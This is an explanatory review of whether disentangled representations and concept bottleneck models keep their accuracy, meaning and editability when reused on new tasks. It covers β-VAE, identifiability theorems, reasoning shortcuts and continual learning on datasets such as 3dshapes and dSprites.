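# Do disentangled representations and concept bottlenecks give interpretability that transfers across tasks?

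## The two families of methods and what it means for interpretability to transfer

An ordinary neural network turns an input, such as an image, into an answer through layers of internal numbers that have no meaning a person can look up. Two lines of research try to make these numbers readable. Disentanglement methods train a network so that each component of its internal representation follows one of the properties that generate the data, such as an object's shape, size or colour. Researchers call these properties factors of variation, and call a representation that mixes them entangled. Concept bottleneck models start from a list of properties that people already have names for, called concepts, and predict those before predicting anything else. In both cases a person should be able to read the internal variables, but it is unclear whether variables that are readable on one task stay useful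 and readable on the next.

*3D Shapes Dataset* (Burgess and Kim, 2018) provides a simple setting for the question, with 480,000 synthetic images of one object in a room. Six factors fully determine each image: the hues of floor, wall and object (ten values each), scale (eight), shape (four) and orientation (fifteen). Suppose someone trains a network on these images to name the shape, and the network has variables a person can read as shape, scale and hue. A new task then depends on scale and shape together. *Is Disentanglement All You Need?* (Kazhdan, Dimanov and colleagues, 2021), which compares the two families side by side, uses a task of this kind. The label is 1 when exactly one of two conditions holds (an exclusive or, XOR): the shape is among the last two of the four, or the scale is above a cut-off.

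The owner of the network hopes to keep its readable variables as they are and train only a new task head for a new task. A task head is the small predictor, often linear, that turns a representation into an answer for one task. She also hopes that the variable she has learned to read as scale still represents scale, and that when she sees its value is wrong for an image, she can overwrite it and get the right answer to the new question.

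People hoped for this kind of transfer before either family took its present form. In *Representation Learning* (2012), Bengio, Courville and Vincent pointed out that one set of features may have to serve several tasks, each relying on a different subset that is hard to know in advance. They concluded that the most robust approach is to separate as many factors as possible while discarding as little information as is practical. *Deep Learning of Representations* (2013) adds that separating the factors should speed up learning, because a learner given a new labelled task can go straight to the few that matter. For named concepts, Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling (2009), in *Learning to detect unseen object classes by between-class attribute transfer*, put a layer of attributes between animal photographs and class names, which let their system detect animals without any training images of them.

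Much of the later evidence comes from 3dshapes and an older image set, dSprites. Matthey, Higgins and colleagues (2017) made *dSprites* as a "unit test" for disentanglement. It contains 737,280 black-and-white images of a square, an ellipse or a heart in six sizes, forty rotations and a 32-by-32 grid of positions. Both sets contain every combination of factor values exactly once, so researchers know the true factor values for each image, and the factors are independent of one another. Factors in the real world are rarely independent. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in the survey *Disentangled Representation Learning*, give the example of a pendulum swinging under a light, where the angle of the pendulum and the position of the light together determine the shadow.

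### The variational autoencoder and the β-VAE

Many disentanglement methods build on the variational autoencoder (VAE), a pair of networks that learn to compress images and rebuild them. The first network, the encoder, takes an image x and outputs a mean μ and a spread σ for each of a few internal variables, called latents. The method then draws a noisy value for each latent, z = μ + σε, where ε is standard Gaussian noise. The second network, the decoder, rebuilds the image from these noisy values alone. Training requires no labels because the networks learn to reproduce the input image.

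Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017), in *β-VAE*, changed the objective of this model by a single number, β. Training maximises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}\left[\log p(x|z)\right] - \beta \, D_{KL}\left(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\right)$$

Here q(z|x) is the encoder's distribution over the latents z for image x, and p(x|z) is the probability the decoder assigns to x given z. The first term measures reconstruction, and it is high when the decoder assigns high probability to the original image given noisy latents sampled from q(z|x).

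The second term is a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, written D with the subscript KL, which measures how far one distribution is from another. The prior, p(z), is a fixed reference distribution, a Gaussian in which every latent has mean 0 and variance 1 and the latents are uncorrelated. For one latent with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the divergence is ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²), which is zero only when μ = 0 and σ = 1. A latent with those values for every image is pure noise and gives the decoder no information about the image. If a latent encodes an image with μ = 2 and σ = 0.1, the divergence is about 3.8 nats (a nat is a unit of information, about 1.44 bits). Setting β = 1 gives the ordinary VAE, and setting it higher increases the penalty on all the information the latents carry.

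In *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE*, Burgess, Higgins and colleagues (2018) offer an explanation for why penalising information could separate shape from scale. They treat the KL term as a limit on how much information the latents can carry about each image. When the limit is tight, training favours whatever improves reconstruction most. In dSprites that is position, since a shape drawn a few pixels off hardly overlaps with the original. As the limit rises, finer detail about position improves reconstruction less and less, until information about scale improves it more. Burgess and colleagues argue that factors which deserve different precision need different noise levels, and therefore different latents, because the encoder sets the noise separately for each latent and cannot correlate it across latents.

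To test the idea, they gave a simplified model the true factors of dSprites and gradually increased its capacity. At 3.1 nats, its reconstructions got only the location right. Size was also right at 7.3 nats, shape at 15.4 and rotation at 23.8. This supports the order in which factors enter, but it is weaker evidence for the separation itself, because the simplified model received its factors already separated. A smaller experiment gives more direct evidence about separation, using images of a blob that varied only in horizontal and vertical position. An ordinary VAE spread these two factors over four latents, while a β-VAE used two.

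Higgins and colleagues measured separation by the accuracy of a linear classifier that predicts, from the differences between pairs of codes, which factor the underlying images had in common. On dSprites, a dataset of two-dimensional shapes, their β-VAE scored 99.2% and the ordinary VAE scored 61.6%. But a higher β makes reconstructions blurrier, and factors that change only a few pixels can disappear. If β is too high, the latents become entangled again because too little capacity remains to keep the factors apart.

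The latents also have no names. Higgins and colleagues identified them by varying each one across its range and seeing how the images changed. In the β-VAE they trained on the two-dimensional shapes, two latents followed position, one followed scale and two followed rotation. None of these followed shape, which would be a problem if the next task were about shape. They report that latents very often line up with factors that make sense to people, but that this is "not guaranteed".

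A later theorem showed that no method can be guaranteed to disentangle the factors from single unlabelled images without built-in bias or supervision. *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Locatello, Poole and colleagues, 2020) gets its supervision from pairs of images that share some factors and differ in a few, which are easy to collect. Two nearby frames from a video of a robot arm are such a pair, since some joints have moved and others have not. Nobody records which factors changed, or how many.

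The encoder processes both images in a pair, and the algorithm computes the KL divergence between the two resulting distributions for each latent. It sets a threshold midway between the largest and smallest divergences and treats every latent below it as shared. For each shared latent, it replaces both distributions with their average, then trains on the β-VAE objective for the two images together. Because a shared latent now has the same distribution for both images, the remaining latents have to encode any difference between them, such as wall hue in two 3dshapes images that are otherwise identical. Training on many pairs with different changes pushes the model to encode each factor separately. The pairs show only that something changed, so a person still has to find out that it was the wall hue.

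### Concept bottleneck models

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) starts with concepts that people have already named. Each training example has an input x, the values c of k concepts, and a label y. A concept bottleneck model (CBM) computes f(g(x)), where g predicts the k concept values from the input and f predicts the label from those values alone. To turn an existing network into a CBM, Koh and colleagues resize one layer to k units and add a loss that trains each unit to match its concept. They built one CBM that grades arthritis in knee x-rays using ten clinical concepts, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, and another that identifies the species in 11,788 bird photographs using 112 attributes, such as wing colour. On 3dshapes, c would list the shape, the scale and the hues.

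There are three ways to train the two functions. Independent training fits g to the true concepts and fits f, separately, on true concepts too, so f first meets g's mistakes at test time. Sequential training fits g first and then fits f on g's predictions, which lets f adapt to the errors that g makes. Joint training fits both at once by minimising

$$\sum_i \left[ L_Y\big(f(g(x_i)),\, y_i\big) + \lambda \sum_j L_{C_j}\big(g_j(x_i),\, c_{ij}\big) \right]$$

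where i runs over the training examples and j over the concepts. The loss L with subscript Y penalises wrong answers, the other loss penalises a wrong value for concept j, and the weight λ sets how much the concepts count against the answer. As λ goes to zero the concept labels drop out, and what remains is an ordinary network with k units in the middle. As λ grows without limit, joint training approaches sequential training. In between, g can bend a concept's value away from the concept when that improves the answer, which is one way for information beyond the concept to get in (leakage).

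The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on the x-rays. Sequential and joint models had a typical error (root mean square) of 0.418 on a severity scale from 0 to 3, compared with 0.441 for a standard network. It did reduce accuracy on birds, where the sequential model misidentified 24.3% of the test photographs, the joint model 19.9%, and the standard network 17.5%.

A person can intervene on the concept layer by replacing the model's value for a concept, and f then recomputes the answer. When Koh and colleagues put in the true values of two concepts, the x-ray error fell from above 0.4 to about 0.3. They took those values from the dataset, though, and did not have a radiologist make the interventions.

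Post-hoc extraction means looking for concepts in a network that is already trained. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, define a concept by examples. A user interested in stripes collects photographs of striped things and some random photographs, runs both sets through the network, and fits a linear classifier to tell them apart by their activations in one layer. The direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary represents "striped", and the slope of the network's zebra score along that direction measures how strongly the score responds to stripes. Kazhdan, Dimanov and colleagues (2020), in *Now You See Me (CME)*, rebuild the network as a concept bottleneck. Using a small set of concept labels, they fit a predictor for each concept at every layer and keep the best one. They then fit a simple model, such as a decision tree, to predict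 the network's outputs from those concepts.

Their results on dSprites bear on an assumption in the opening case. Kazhdan and colleagues trained one network to name the shape and another to name the combination of shape and scale, and both reached 100% accuracy. With concept labels for only 100 images, they could accurately read shape from the first network, but not scale or the other concepts. They could read both shape and scale from the second. A network trained only to name shapes may therefore lack a readable variable for scale. Something else in training has to preserve scale, either a decoder that must redraw the object at the right size or a concept loss that includes scale.

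Koh and colleagues found that post-hoc linear predictors on a standard network got the bird attributes wrong about 9% of the time, compared with about 3% for their bottlenecks. They add that even an accurate predictor would give no clean way to intervene, because it is unclear how to change the network's activations to alter one concept and nothing else.

### Three tests of transfer

The network's owner hopes that, after the task changes, the variables will still support accurate answers, keep their meaning and allow a person to control the output. These are separate claims, and each needs its own test on the new task. The accuracy test is to train a new task head and count the errors. The meaning test is to compare each variable with the true factor or concept on the new task's images. The control test is to have a person edit a variable and check whether the answer changes correctly.

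A model can score perfectly on the accuracy test and fail the other two. In a version of the XOR task with two yes-or-no concepts, "large" and "round", the label is 1 when exactly one of them is true. Retraining the whole model on these new labels without any concept labels could invert both units, so that the "large" unit is 1 for small objects and the "round" unit is 1 for objects that are not round.

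| Object | Right label | Unit "large" | Unit "round" | Answer | Answer after a person corrects "large" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| small, not round | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| small, round | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| large, not round | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| large, round | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Every answer is right even though every concept value is wrong. A person who corrects only "large" turns a right answer into a wrong one in all four cases. If she corrects both units, the answer is right again, so an experimenter who only replaced all the concepts at once would miss the fault. Training on the labels alone cannot prevent this inversion, because the inverted arrangement fits the labels as well as the intended one.

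Something similar happened in practice, even without a change of task. Koh and colleagues trained a joint model on the x-rays with λ = 0.01, which put nearly all the weight on the grade, and found that replacing its concept values with the true ones slightly raised the error. The bird results are more worrying. The joint model had the lowest species error and the lowest concept error of the three bottlenecks, yet it was the only one whose answers did not improve under intervention. This may be partly because f takes unbounded scores in that model. A true value of 0 or 1 has no exact equivalent among those scores, so they had to substitute an arbitrary high or low one. When they connected f to probabilities instead, interventions worked better, but the species error rose from 19.9% to 22.4%. High average concept accuracy is therefore evidence that the concept values mean what their labels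 say, but weak evidence that correcting them will improve the model's answers.

An average score can also make results on the meaning test look better than they are. On the bird images, the concept predictors that Kazhdan and colleagues extracted had an average F1 score (a measure that combines missed and false detections) of 86%, but they got at least four of the 112 attributes wrong for a quarter of the test images.

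The tests can also disagree in the opposite direction. A linear task head given perfect values for "large" and "round" will still fail when the label is their XOR, because no weighted sum of the two with a cut-off can compute it. This failure is due to the head, since the variables have kept their meaning.

Whether interpretability transfers also depends on what is new about the task. In the opening case, only the label is new. If the owner freezes the part of the network that computes the variables, each variable keeps the same value on each image, so its meaning cannot change, though any existing faults remain. The risks come from retraining that part, or from a new head that uses information in a variable that the old head did not use.

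When the images change but the labels stay the same, a model can predict the concepts less accurately. Koh and colleagues pasted photographed birds onto new backgrounds, so that each species appeared against one kind of background in training and another in testing. The standard network misidentified the species of 62.7% of the birds, while the bottleneck models misidentified 48% to 50%. Concept predictions lost less accuracy than species predictions, but their error was about 7%, roughly double the error on the ordinary photographs. Koh and colleagues would not expect an arbitrary set of concepts to give this protection against changes in background.

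Lampert and colleagues tested their system on kinds of animals and class labels that were both absent from the training images. A failure in this experiment is harder to trace, because the attribute detectors may make errors on a new kind of animal, or they may work well but the attributes may not be enough to tell the new classes apart.

### What each family gives up at the start

Disentanglement needs few or no labels, and it can find factors that nobody thought to list. Higgins and colleagues found latents for the width and leg style of chairs in a dataset with no labels for either. But somebody has to work out afterwards what each latent means, either by eye or by fitting a predictor from the latents to named concepts, as Kazhdan and colleagues did in their 2021 comparison. Fitting the predictor requires concept labels, which removes part of the advantage of learning the latents with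 few or none.

The concepts in a concept bottleneck are named from the start, but people have to annotate the training data with them. The bird dataset has 112 attributes for each of 11,788 photographs, or about 1.3 million values. These were noisy enough that Koh and colleagues replaced them with a majority vote per species, so if most crows in the data have black wings, every crow is labeled as having black wings. Annotation can be worth the effort where training examples are scarce. On the x-rays, a sequential bottleneck trained on a quarter of the data did about as well as a standard network trained on all of it.

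The list of concepts also limits which new tasks the model can do. Suppose the bottleneck on 3dshapes covers shape and the hues but not scale, and half the objects lie above the scale cut-off in the new task. A model that has only the listed concepts can then do no better than chance on the XOR label, because shape alone gives no information about it. If the model does better, its values for the listed concepts must also contain information about scale. Koh and colleagues discuss adding a direct path from the input to the answer, alongside the concepts. This would make up for what the list leaves out, but it would weaken control. A person who corrects a concept could no longer be sure of the effect, because the direct path may carry the same concept uncorrected.

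## What theory says about recovering the intended concepts

A β-VAE trained on unlabelled images may learn one latent for scale and another for hue, or two latents that each mix scale and hue. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved that the images alone are not enough to distinguish these outcomes.

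### The impossibility theorem

Suppose that scale and hue, suitably standardised, are independent Gaussian variables z₁ and z₂ with mean 0 and variance 1, and that a generator g turns them into an image x = g(z₁, z₂). Rotating the pair by 45 degrees gives two new variables:

$$u_1 = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad u_2 = \frac{z_2 - z_1}{\sqrt{2}}$$

The joint density of z₁ and z₂ is proportional to exp(−(z₁² + z₂²)/2), so it depends only on the distance from the origin. A rotation preserves distances (u₁² + u₂² = z₁² + z₂²) and areas. The new variables therefore have the same joint density as the old ones, which makes them independent standard Gaussians too. The rotation is also reversible, so a second generator

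$$g'(u_1, u_2) = g\left(\frac{u_1 - u_2}{\sqrt{2}},\ \frac{u_1 + u_2}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

produces exactly the same images with the same probabilities. In the original account of the data, the underlying factors are scale and hue. In the rotated account they are two blends of scale and hue, and enlarging an object by one unit while keeping its hue raises u₁ by 0.71 and lowers u₂ by 0.71.

A method trained only on images gets the same data under both accounts, so its representation cannot depend on which account is true. If its latents separate z₁ from z₂, they mix u₁ with u₂, so the method is wrong under one of the accounts. More images do not help, because both accounts produce the same distribution of images. The result holds even with infinite data, as *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out, although simple methods that learn from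 labels become reliable in that limit.

The general theorem applies to any two or more independent factors that have a density. Infinitely many invertible functions leave the factors' joint distribution unchanged while making every new variable depend on every old one (the derivative of each output with respect to each input is nonzero almost everywhere). The factors need not be Gaussian. For example, one can convert uniform factors to Gaussians through their quantiles, rotate them, and convert back.

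The theorem doesn't cover factors with a few discrete values, but a similar trick can work on them. If "large" and "round" are independent and each is true half the time, the same holds for "large" and "large or round but not both". This second pair also carries the same information about each object as the first.

Independent component analysis, which tries to unmix signals such as overlapping voices, faces a related obstacle. Locatello and colleagues cite a 1999 result by Hyvärinen and Pajunen, who showed that nonlinear mixtures of independent signals have no unique solution. Linear mixtures do have one if the signals are not Gaussian, so recovery depends on assumptions about both the mixing and the data. Locatello and colleagues' theorem implies that disentanglement similarly needs assumptions about both the method and the data. The method must select one of the equivalent solutions, and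 the data must be such that this solution is the true one.

The β-VAE does have a preference of this kind, because its encoder adds independent noise to each latent. Suppose the best noise level is a standard deviation of 0.1 for scale and 0.5 for hue. After the rotation, the noise on u₁ and u₂ has a correlation of about 0.92, which the encoder cannot produce, so training favours the unrotated solution. If the best noise level is the same for both factors, the rotated noise is still independent, and the β-VAE objective has the same value at every angle. Whether the preference helps depends on the data. In the experiments that accompany the theorem, random seeds and training settings mattered more than the choice of method, and good models could not be identified without labels.

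The model can still answer accurately on a new task, because the rotated variables contain all the information in the original ones, and any linear task head on z₁ and z₂ has an exact equivalent on u₁ and u₂. But an owner who reads u₁ as scale misreads it, and editing it also changes the hue.

### What image pairs restore

Pairs of images that share some factors can rule out the rotation. If two images have the same scale but different hues, the difference in hue changes u₁ and u₂ equally, so the images share neither rotated variable. A model that must represent each pair with one shared and one changed variable therefore cannot use the rotated variables.

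Locatello and colleagues turned this observation into a theorem for the image-pair method described earlier. They assume independent, continuous factors and a smooth generator with a smooth inverse, so that each image determines its factors. The number of factors that change within a pair must be fixed and known. The pairs must also isolate every factor, which means that each factor must have some chance of being the only one that stays constant in both of two randomly drawn pairs. Isolation fails if one joint of a robot arm never moves without another and vice versa, because no combination of pairs separates the two joints.

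Given unlimited pairs, every model of this form that matches their distribution has exactly one latent for each factor. This is an identifiability result, meaning that the data and the assumptions determine the latents up to specified changes. Here, the latents may be in a different order, and each may be distorted by its own invertible function. For example, the fifth latent might represent scale, with its values reversed and compressed at one end.

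These remaining ambiguities are harmless only for some purposes. The owner can find the scale latent by comparing a few labelled images, but she also has to calibrate it before she can enter a corrected size by hand. A linear head can still apply a cut-off to scale, because a smooth invertible distortion either preserves or reverses the order of the sizes. It may fail on a task that depends on a weighted sum of scale and hue, because that sum may not be a linear function of the separately distorted latents. The theorem covers the meaning test once the latents are named and calibrated, but it does not guarantee that a simple new head will be accurate.

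Locatello and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions may not hold in practice. Their algorithm works with finite data and an approximate fit. To estimate how many factors changed, it uses a rule of thumb that they can guarantee only when the encoder is already disentangled. The 3dshapes dataset also violates the assumption that factors are continuous, because it has only four shapes and ten hues.

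Direct labels are another way to recover the intended concepts. Locatello (2021), in *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning*, reports that imprecise factor labels on 0.01% to 0.5% of the images were enough to train and select disentangled models on seven datasets. For a dataset the size of 3dshapes, that is 48 to 2,400 images. This finding is experimental and is not guaranteed to hold for other data. Labels from several tasks can also identify factors under conditions described in the next section.

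### Alignment with a person's vocabulary

A latent that depends on only one factor can still be unreadable. Suppose a latent assigns the eight sizes in 3dshapes, from smallest to largest, the values 5, 2, 8, 1, 7, 3, 6 and 4. It counts as disentangled because it depends on size alone, but its value would jump up and down as an object grows.

Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023), in *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, treat interpretability as a matter of transferring names. They imagine a person with a knob for each concept she understands, who turns one knob at a time and watches the machine's variables. If she can tell which variable responds to "size", she gives it that name. The variables are aligned with her concepts when they meet two conditions:

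- Each variable follows a single concept, and does not move when someone forces the other concepts to change.
- As that concept increases, the variable always rises or always falls, on average over any noise.

The one-concept condition is provably equivalent to disentanglement. Alignment is therefore strictly stronger than disentanglement, because it also requires the latent to change steadily. The scrambled size latent does not change steadily, so it fails alignment.

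GlanceNets (2022), by the same three researchers, introduced an earlier version of this definition. A GlanceNet divides its internal variables into a readable part, which alone is used to predict the answer, and a remainder that helps to reconstruct the image. The 2022 definition assumed that some of the factors that generate the data are concepts a person already understands. The 2023 account also allows a person's concepts to differ from those factors. For example, a shopper understands the redness of an apple but not the biological processes that produce it, and a colour-blind observer cannot see some distinctions that are present in the image. A doctor and a patient may also need different vocabularies for the same scan.

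For a continuous factor such as scale, the image-pair theorem already implies both conditions, because a continuous invertible function of one variable must be either strictly increasing or strictly decreasing. But the theorem only shows alignment with the factors that generated the images, and no assumption about the images can establish whether a particular user thinks in those factors.

The difference between independence and alignment is clearer when concepts are correlated. Suppose larger objects tend to be redder because of how someone collected the data, so that standardised scale (z₁) and hue (z₂) have a correlation of 0.8. Marconato, Passerini and Teso still count scale and hue as disentangled, since one could repaint an object without resizing it. Latents aligned with them must then be correlated too, but a VAE's prior has independent latents. If the factors are jointly Gaussian,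 z₁ and (z₂ − 0.8z₁)/0.6 fit that prior exactly, while z₁ and z₂ do not. The objective can therefore reward a second latent that stands for "redder than usual for its size". A person who reads that latent as hue will be wrong on a new dataset where size and colour are unrelated.

Concepts can also influence each other directly. In the earlier example of the pendulum and the light, turning the pendulum's knob also moves the shadow, so a person cannot expect only one variable to respond. For such cases, Marconato and colleagues connect interpretability to causal abstraction, which roughly requires interventions on the detailed system and on the simplified description to give matching results. Requiring independent latents here would remove a relationship the person knows is real.

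Alignment also rules out leakage. Marconato and colleagues describe a model that learns shape and size on dSprites from full labels for both. A new head then has to predict, from the shape and size variables alone, whether the shape lies nearer the top-right or the bottom-left corner. If it does better than chance, those variables contain information about position, so high accuracy can be evidence that they do not have their intended meaning. Aligned variables would not respond to position, so the head could do no better than chance.

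### Reasoning shortcuts

A unit in a concept bottleneck can be relied on to represent the concept it is named after only if training includes labels for that concept. Neuro-symbolic models, which combine neural networks with logical rules, are often trained without such labels. Typically, a network predicts concepts, a fixed rule computes an answer from them, and training uses labels only for the answer.

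*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) describes a car that must stop for pedestrians and for red lights. A network that mistakes every pedestrian for a red light still stops whenever it should. This is a reasoning shortcut, a wrong assignment of concepts that yields the right answers on the training task. The error matters once the rule changes, as in an ambulance that may cross red lights during an emergency. There, the same network would drive on with people in the road.

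The XOR model from the previous section, with its "large" and "round" units both inverted, is also a shortcut. Suppose the owner reuses these units for a new task, where the label is 1 only for objects that are both large and round (c₁ AND c₂).

| Object | Units "large", "round" | Right label | Fixed AND rule | Retrained head | Retrained head after a person corrects both units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
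| small, not round | 1, 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| small, round | 1, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| large, not round | 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| large, round | 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

If all four kinds of object are equally common, the fixed rule is right on half the objects. Retraining the head restores full accuracy, because the head can learn to answer 1 exactly when both units are 0. The units' names are still wrong, and control is worse than on the XOR task, where correcting both units left the answer right. The retrained head is fitted to inverted values, so setting both units to their true values makes it wrong on half the objects.

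Retraining cannot repair every shortcut, though. Marconato and colleagues count the ways to assign each of the four true combinations to a predicted one. Of the 4⁴ = 256 possible assignments, 16 always give the right XOR label. One of these is correct and the other 15 are shortcuts. Only three shortcuts keep all four combinations distinct, while the other 12 merge some of them. For example, one predicts "neither" both for objects that are large and round and for objects that are neither. No head can then tell these two kinds apart, so accuracy on the AND task cannot exceed 75%, the same as always answering 0. Each label with M possible concept combinations multiplies the number of assignments that give the right label by Mᴹ, so the number of shortcuts rises quickly as the concept list grows.

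More data of the same kind does not remove these shortcuts, because all 15 give the right answer for every possible object. Marconato and colleagues find that the number of shortcuts depends on the rule, the concept combinations that appear in training, the training objective, and the range of assignments the network can learn.

A rule that gives each combination of concept values its own label, such as 2c₁ + c₂, has no shortcuts if all the labels appear in training. XOR and AND each give some combinations the same label. Restricting the network to process two separate objects one at a time and predict one concept for each removes 14 of the 15 XOR shortcuts, leaving only the full inversion. A reconstruction loss discourages assignments that merge visibly different inputs, but it doesn't remove the inversion either, because a decoder can reconstruct an object from inverted values as easily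 as from correct ones.

Addition illustrates the effect of the training examples. A network that reads handwritten digits one at a time, and is trained only on 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5, could read the images of 2, 3, 4 and 5 as 4, 1, 3 and 6. Adding the examples 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 forces the correct reading of all four. A second task on the same digits sometimes helps. Marconato and colleagues show that also training the network to predict which digit is larger leaves another wrong reading possible, and they recommend using the product instead. With only the two original pairs, however, the sum and product are not enough, because swapping 4 with 5 and 2 with 3 changes neither. Sum, product and comparison together leave only the correct reading.

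The most direct way to recover the intended concepts is to train on concept labels. But in the worst case, the labels have to cover every combination of concepts, because a flexible enough network could fit the labelled combinations and predict the wrong concepts for the rest.

### When the task head is learned too

In an ordinary concept bottleneck, the head has to learn the rule. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025) studied this case without assuming any concept labels in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*. When the rule is learned, errors in the concepts and errors in the head can compensate for each other. If the task is to tell whether the sum of two digits from 0 to 4 is odd, a model with the correct rule built in has 64 possible shortcuts, while a model that also learns the rule has about 100,000.

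Bortolotti and colleagues say that a model has the intended semantics if each learned concept matches one true concept, up to reordering and an invertible relabelling of its values, and if the head undoes these changes before applying the right rule. By this standard, the inverted units with a retrained head are not a shortcut. The concepts have no names until somebody assigns them, and a few labelled examples would show that the unit for size is inverted. If the unit is already named "large", however, the same inversion is a mistake. Renaming concepts afterwards can correct reordering or inversion, but it cannot recover distinctions that the model has merged.

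They prove that the intended semantics follow under the following conditions:

- Each input determines its true concepts, and the concepts determine the label.
- No shortcut exists among the models that assign one definite concept combination to each true combination and one definite label to each concept combination.
- The head gains nothing from hedging: spreading probability over two concept combinations with different answers never makes it more confident than the better of the two would.
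- Training reaches the best possible fit to the true distribution of inputs and labels.

This guarantee covers more than the image-pair theorem because it includes the head. The model answers the task correctly even for concept combinations absent from training. Once a person has worked out the names and the relabelling, the model's concepts keep their meaning and respond correctly to edits, and the person can also apply a new fixed rule to them.

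The experiments fit the theory. On digit addition, which has no shortcuts when the network reads each digit separately, a bottleneck without concept labels had F1 scores of at least 0.98 for both answers and concepts. On the odd-or-even task, it scored 0.90 for answers but 0.09 for concepts. DeepProbLog, a system that reasons with given rules, had the correct rule and scored 0.99 for answers, but still scored only 0.43 for concepts.

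Bortolotti and colleagues then left out of training all pairs with an even digit followed by an odd one. Without supervision of the concepts or the rule, the answer score fell from 0.99 on familiar kinds of pairs to 0.01 on the missing kind. A head that subtracts the second digit's parity from the first digit's would behave this way, since it gives 0 or 1 on every training pair and −1 on the missing ones. With full concept labels, the score on the missing pairs was only 0.40. The remaining errors must come largely from the head, which could fit the training pairs without learning the full rule. Also training the head on true concepts paired with the correct answers raised the score to 0.97. A model can therefore learn the intended concepts from labels and still give wrong answers on new combinations of them.

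### Reusing concepts in a sequence of tasks

Shortcuts do more harm when a model keeps training as new tasks arrive. Marconato, Bontempo and colleagues (2023), in *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning*, studied sequences of tasks where the data and rules change but the concepts should keep their meaning. In one example, a model must say whether two objects have the same colour. The first task contains only grey and red objects, and the second only green and blue ones. The model can answer every question in both tasks with two colour concepts, for instance by treating green as grey and blue as red. It then fails when a later task compares a green object with a grey one.

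A digit benchmark in the same study shows how little the labels may constrain the concepts a network learns. Its first task contains only the sums 0 + 6 = 6, 4 + 6 = 10, 2 + 8 = 10 and 4 + 8 = 12. If the network reads images of 6 as some value a, it must read 0 as 6 − a, 4 as 10 − a, 8 as a + 2 and 2 as 8 − a to get every sum right. All five values are valid digits when a is any whole number from 1 to 6, so six readings fit the data, but only a = 6 is correct.

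Continual-learning methods usually replay stored examples from earlier tasks so that the model does not forget the answers. This can preserve a shortcut, because a model using the shortcut still answers the old examples correctly. Marconato and colleagues instead label the concepts in a few examples and also replay the model's earlier concept predictions, penalising any change in them. They prove that, whatever the rules of the past tasks, the model's average loss on them has a bound that depends on the previous model's loss and on how much the concept predictions have changed. Freezing the concept predictor reduces this change to zero. The bound protects accuracy on old tasks but does not make the concepts correct, so freezing the predictor also preserves any errors in its concepts.

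In their tests, DeepProbLog without concept labels was right on about 10% of unseen digit combinations and 25% of unseen object combinations. Adding concept labels to ordinary replay barely raised these figures, because the model learned good concepts on one task and corrupted them on the next. Compared with ordinary replay, concept replay raised accuracy on unseen combinations by about 40 percentage points for digits and 60 for objects. Concept labels for 1% of the training data, about 30 digit examples or 12 object examples per task, produced most of this gain. These are synthetic problems with clean concepts, and the same number of labels may help less on photographs.

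### Assumptions that real data break

The shortcut theorems assume that each input shows all of its concepts. A photograph of a bird from behind, for example, does not show the colour of its breast. The theorems also assume that the concepts determine the answer. The lower species accuracy of Koh and colleagues' bottlenecks suggests that the bird attributes omit useful information, although training difficulties could also explain part of the gap.

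Training data can also cover too few combinations of concepts. Koh and colleagues gave every bird of a species the same attribute values, so their training data contain at most one combination per species. A head trained on these labels has little evidence about the effect of changing one attribute while the others stay fixed, which is the change a person makes when correcting a single attribute.

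The guarantees also assume that the model fits the true distribution perfectly, and a model with small errors in its answers can have larger errors in its concepts. Marconato and colleagues review a bound on the concept error for networks that read k inputs with one shared concept predictor. The bound applies to addition but not to XOR, and it is on the order of the kth root of the answer error. For pairs of digits (k = 2), cutting the answer error by a factor of 100 lowers the bound by only a factor of 10.

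Their survey of remedies includes one dataset of real driving scenes, BDD-OIA. Researchers have tried four of the remedies on it: concept labels, a few labelled examples as prototypes for each concept, concept labels inferred from the answers, and a penalty that spreads predictions over more concepts. None prevented all the shortcuts, although concept labels and prototypes had done so on the synthetic benchmarks.

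## What theory says about using separated factors on a new task

Suppose a model has recovered the factors, so that each latent follows one of them, such as scale or hue. *Synergies between Disentanglement and Sparsity* (Lachapelle, Deleu and colleagues, 2023) shows when a new task head on these latents is more accurate, or needs fewer labelled images, than a head on latents that mix the factors. An ordinary linear head gains nothing from the separation, but a head does benefit when the task depends on few factors and training pushes the head to use few variables.

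### Equal accuracy from mixed and separated features

The analysis compares representations that differ by an invertible linear map, such as the rotation in the previous section. If f(x) lists the true factors of image x, the learned representation is Lf(x), where L is an invertible matrix. The representation is disentangled if L only reorders and rescales the factors, and entangled otherwise. Lachapelle and colleagues cite earlier work showing that many common methods, including classification networks and language models, determine their representations only up to an invertible linear map.

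Suppose scale (z₁) and hue (z₂) are independent factors with mean 0 and variance 1, and the learned features are a = z₁ + z₂ and b = z₁ − z₂. The new task is to predict scale. A head on the true factors puts weight 1 on z₁ and 0 on z₂. A head on the learned features can do equally well, because z₁ = ½a + ½b.

The same substitution works for any task and any L. A head with weights W on the true factors has an exact counterpart with weights WL⁻¹ on the learned features:

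$$\left(W L^{-1}\right)\left(L f(x)\right) = W f(x)$$

Unregularised training, which puts no penalty or limit on the weights, finds the head that makes the training labels most probable. The same predictors can be built on either representation, so training finds the same one with both, and the two heads make the same prediction for every image, including new ones. The proof holds only if the best fit is unique, which in linear regression requires at least as many examples as features.

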